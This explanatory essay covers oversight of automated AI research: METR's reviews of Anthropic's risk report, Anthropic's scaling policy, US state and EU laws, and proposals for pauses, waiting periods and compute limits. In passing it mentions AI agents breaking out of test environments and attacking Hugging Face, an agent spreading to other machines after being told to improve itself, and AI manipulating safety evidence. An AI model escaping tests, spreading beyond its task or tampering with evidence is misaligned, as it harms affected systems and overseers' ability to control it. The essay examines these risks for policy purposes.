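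On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who quoted the statement, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

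Cotra's reading fits METR's central estimate of a doubling, but that estimate is very uncertain and covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities as a whole. Because the measurement is so imprecise, it matters a lot what the company must do when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which it could hardly have done in August with an estimate just under two. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as crossed only once Anthropic determines that it has been.

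### What a crossing would require

Crossing the threshold would not force Anthropic to stop. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises.

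The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include:

- unconventional research projects on protecting the weights from the best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI then searches for problems;
- systematic alignment tests;
- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than participants in its public bug-bounty programs do.

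The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone. A developer whose models crossed the threshold should make a strong argument that not even a leading state or the developer's own chief executive could use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. If AI did much of the analysis behind this argument, the developer should also consider whether AI had manipulated the evidence.

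It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

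However, neither promise applies if Anthropic crosses the threshold with a careless rival three months behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Given how close the leading developers are, this situation seems at least as likely as the two the policy covers, and it is the most likely to lead to an unsafe race.

### Whether a developer can judge its own threshold

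Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers models past the threshold and redacts information that readers need to assess the risk. But Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold and whether readers need the redacted information. The review therefore becomes compulsory only after the company has answered the question on which an outside opinion would be most useful. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review.

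The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who give final approval to each risk report, are both co-founders of Anthropic and so have a stake in the decision. Outside reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

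This tempts a company to hide a crossing, but it may also tempt it to announce one, because news of rapid self-improvement might attract investors as well as regulators. A company is also liable for misleading statements in an S-1, which may help explain why "may imminently meet" sounds more forthcoming than "not yet by a factor of 2". But nearly three months passed between the two statements, and Anthropic may simply have moved closer to the threshold.

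Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny than its policy required. The terms were still restrictive for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and requested only minor changes. For the November assessment of acceleration, METR had far more data and sole control of its conclusions, but not of which evidence it could publish. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions in this assessment made METR's work harder to check.

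The reviews also arrive late. METR published its opinion of the July 15 models 113 days after that date. If the pace of progress had doubled, the company would by then have made about seven months' worth of progress at the old pace. A review can inform a decision to keep using a model for research only if it comes before the model has helped build its successor.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, nevertheless credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Without these reports, nobody outside the company would know how close the estimate was to two. A threshold that a developer measures can evidently produce a useful warning, but to produce a delay as well, it would need an outside judge and a rule for uncertain cases, such as counting a 20% chance of having crossed as a crossing.

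### What the laws reach

In the United States, Chan and Huamani write, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the main rules for leading developers come from the states. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act, which applies to models on the EU market wherever their developers are:

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
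| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
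| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties generally above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable against these providers since August 2026 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require such audits. The audits could partly solve the problem of a company judging itself, though an annual audit is slow compared with the current pace of development.

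The California and New York laws mainly require a developer to write down how it will manage catastrophic risks. Neither sets a maximum pace for self-improvement. California can fine a developer that breaks its own plan, but the developer may change the plan if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic deals with California's law, SB 53, in a separate compliance document, so its promise about a doubling may have no legal force. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would pay for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 spending rate.

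California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, which matter most for a self-improvement loop. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

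The 10^26 threshold may leave a gap, though, because Kaplan says some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less compute. A single larger model makes the company a frontier developer, but duties that apply to each frontier model might not cover the smaller ones. In its June proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. The spending test would cover a company that sells nothing and keeps its models for its own research. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may take less and less compute to train.

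The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

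The lawyers' argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran the few others. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The attack did reach the real world, but the Act defines that phrase with planned trials in mind. If the lawyers are right, a company could run a whole self-improvement loop in its laboratory and come under the Act only when it released the result. For models already on the market, the Commission can carry out its own evaluations, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

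A private person who runs an open-weight model at home is almost entirely outside these laws. Ten hours of training on one H100 takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, a seven-millionth of California's threshold. The EU's rules for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

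Such a person is still subject to ordinary criminal law. Robert Tappan Morris, whose program spread across the internet in 1988, was the first person convicted of a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a conviction would not remove the copies, and to get one a prosecutor has to find the person and then prove intent. Intent would be difficult to prove if the owner had only typed "improve yourself" and the agent had broken into other machines without being told to.

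### A pause that others can verify

In June, Anthropic conditionally supported a pause. Favaro and Clark wrote in their essay that the company expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This would require several well-funded labs in several countries to take part, and an agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

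Favaro and Clark themselves raised the main objection, which is that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, the chips have many other uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or a tenth of the chips in one of the largest data centers of late 2025. An inspector could easily find the building, but would then have to establish what a tenth of its chips were being used for.

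They also noted that arms-control treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had verified compliance, though the methods and the trust took decades to build. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supports the company's warning but argues that it understated the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

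Anthropic could pause immediately on its own. Favaro and Clark thought this would achieve much less, because it would only change which company was in the lead. That is a reasonable prediction about Anthropic's rivals, but every company near the frontier can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A company that paused alone would at least keep its own best model from building a successor during the pause.

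### A letter and a waiting period

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so people who disagree about the right speed can all sign the letter. The drawback is that the signatories' employers can continue as before while the tools are being developed.

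In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but outlined a law for leading developers:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- independent evaluators inside the companies;
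- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one.

The waiting period is the only one of these aimed directly at the self-improvement loop. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each much stronger model. A wait of 75 days makes the cycle about 60% longer. If AI later cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait makes the cycle almost five times as long. However fast building becomes, the company can't produce more than about four to six such generations a year. The rule would therefore delay development relatively little while progress is slow and have its largest effect during an explosion. It would also give evaluators time to examine each model before it helps build its successor.

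But somebody has to decide what "much stronger" means, and this is as hard to measure as a doubling. A company might also avoid the wait by advancing in small steps, since four improvements of 5% compound to more than 21%. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Improved scaffolds would be harder to deal with, because they can raise a system's abilities a lot without any new model.

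Rivals outside the law's reach would not have to wait. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if the leader made no other progress. The loss would probably be smaller, because people and older models could keep working, but a country that adopted the rule alone would still lose part of its lead with each generation. Anthropic does not intend to follow it alone either. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company will accept evaluators on its premises but wants the rest to apply to the whole industry.

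David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by burdening smaller competitors. Anthropic does have something to gain, because it already restricts how customers can use its best model in AI development, and a government that can block training could block a competitor's training.

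On the other hand, the revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt nearly all startups, and a waiting period would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic. The charge is more convincing against the power to block training, because the effect of that power depends on who advises the government about which runs are risky. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by keeping people with a stake in any AI company out of those decisions.

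### Tracking or limiting research compute

Governments could also limit the chips that a company uses for research. This limit would have to include experiments, because a limit on the size of a single training run would probably miss most of the research.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much limiting research compute would slow software progress. If a company halved its research compute and kept its labor constant, progress would fall to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its previous speed. Halving the speed would require cutting compute by almost four fifths. A limit would slow progress much more if experiments are a hard bottleneck, as sceptics of a software explosion believe, but only a little if agents can easily replace experiments with more thinking. It would therefore be least effective in the case people fear most, in which AI keeps accelerating on the chips it already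 has.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Experiments run as many small jobs on the same chips that serve customers, and a company could mislabel some of them. Whistleblower protections would help, because hundreds of employees know what the chips are used for.

Requiring companies to report their research compute would be much easier than limiting it. The figures, together with staff numbers and the pace of progress, could show whether AI or additional chips were driving an acceleration. Companies object that such numbers would help their competitors, but they could report them confidentially to a government agency. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would let lawmakers see the evidence that METR had to leave out, but it would provide only one snapshot, and regular reports are needed to tell whether the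 pace is still rising.
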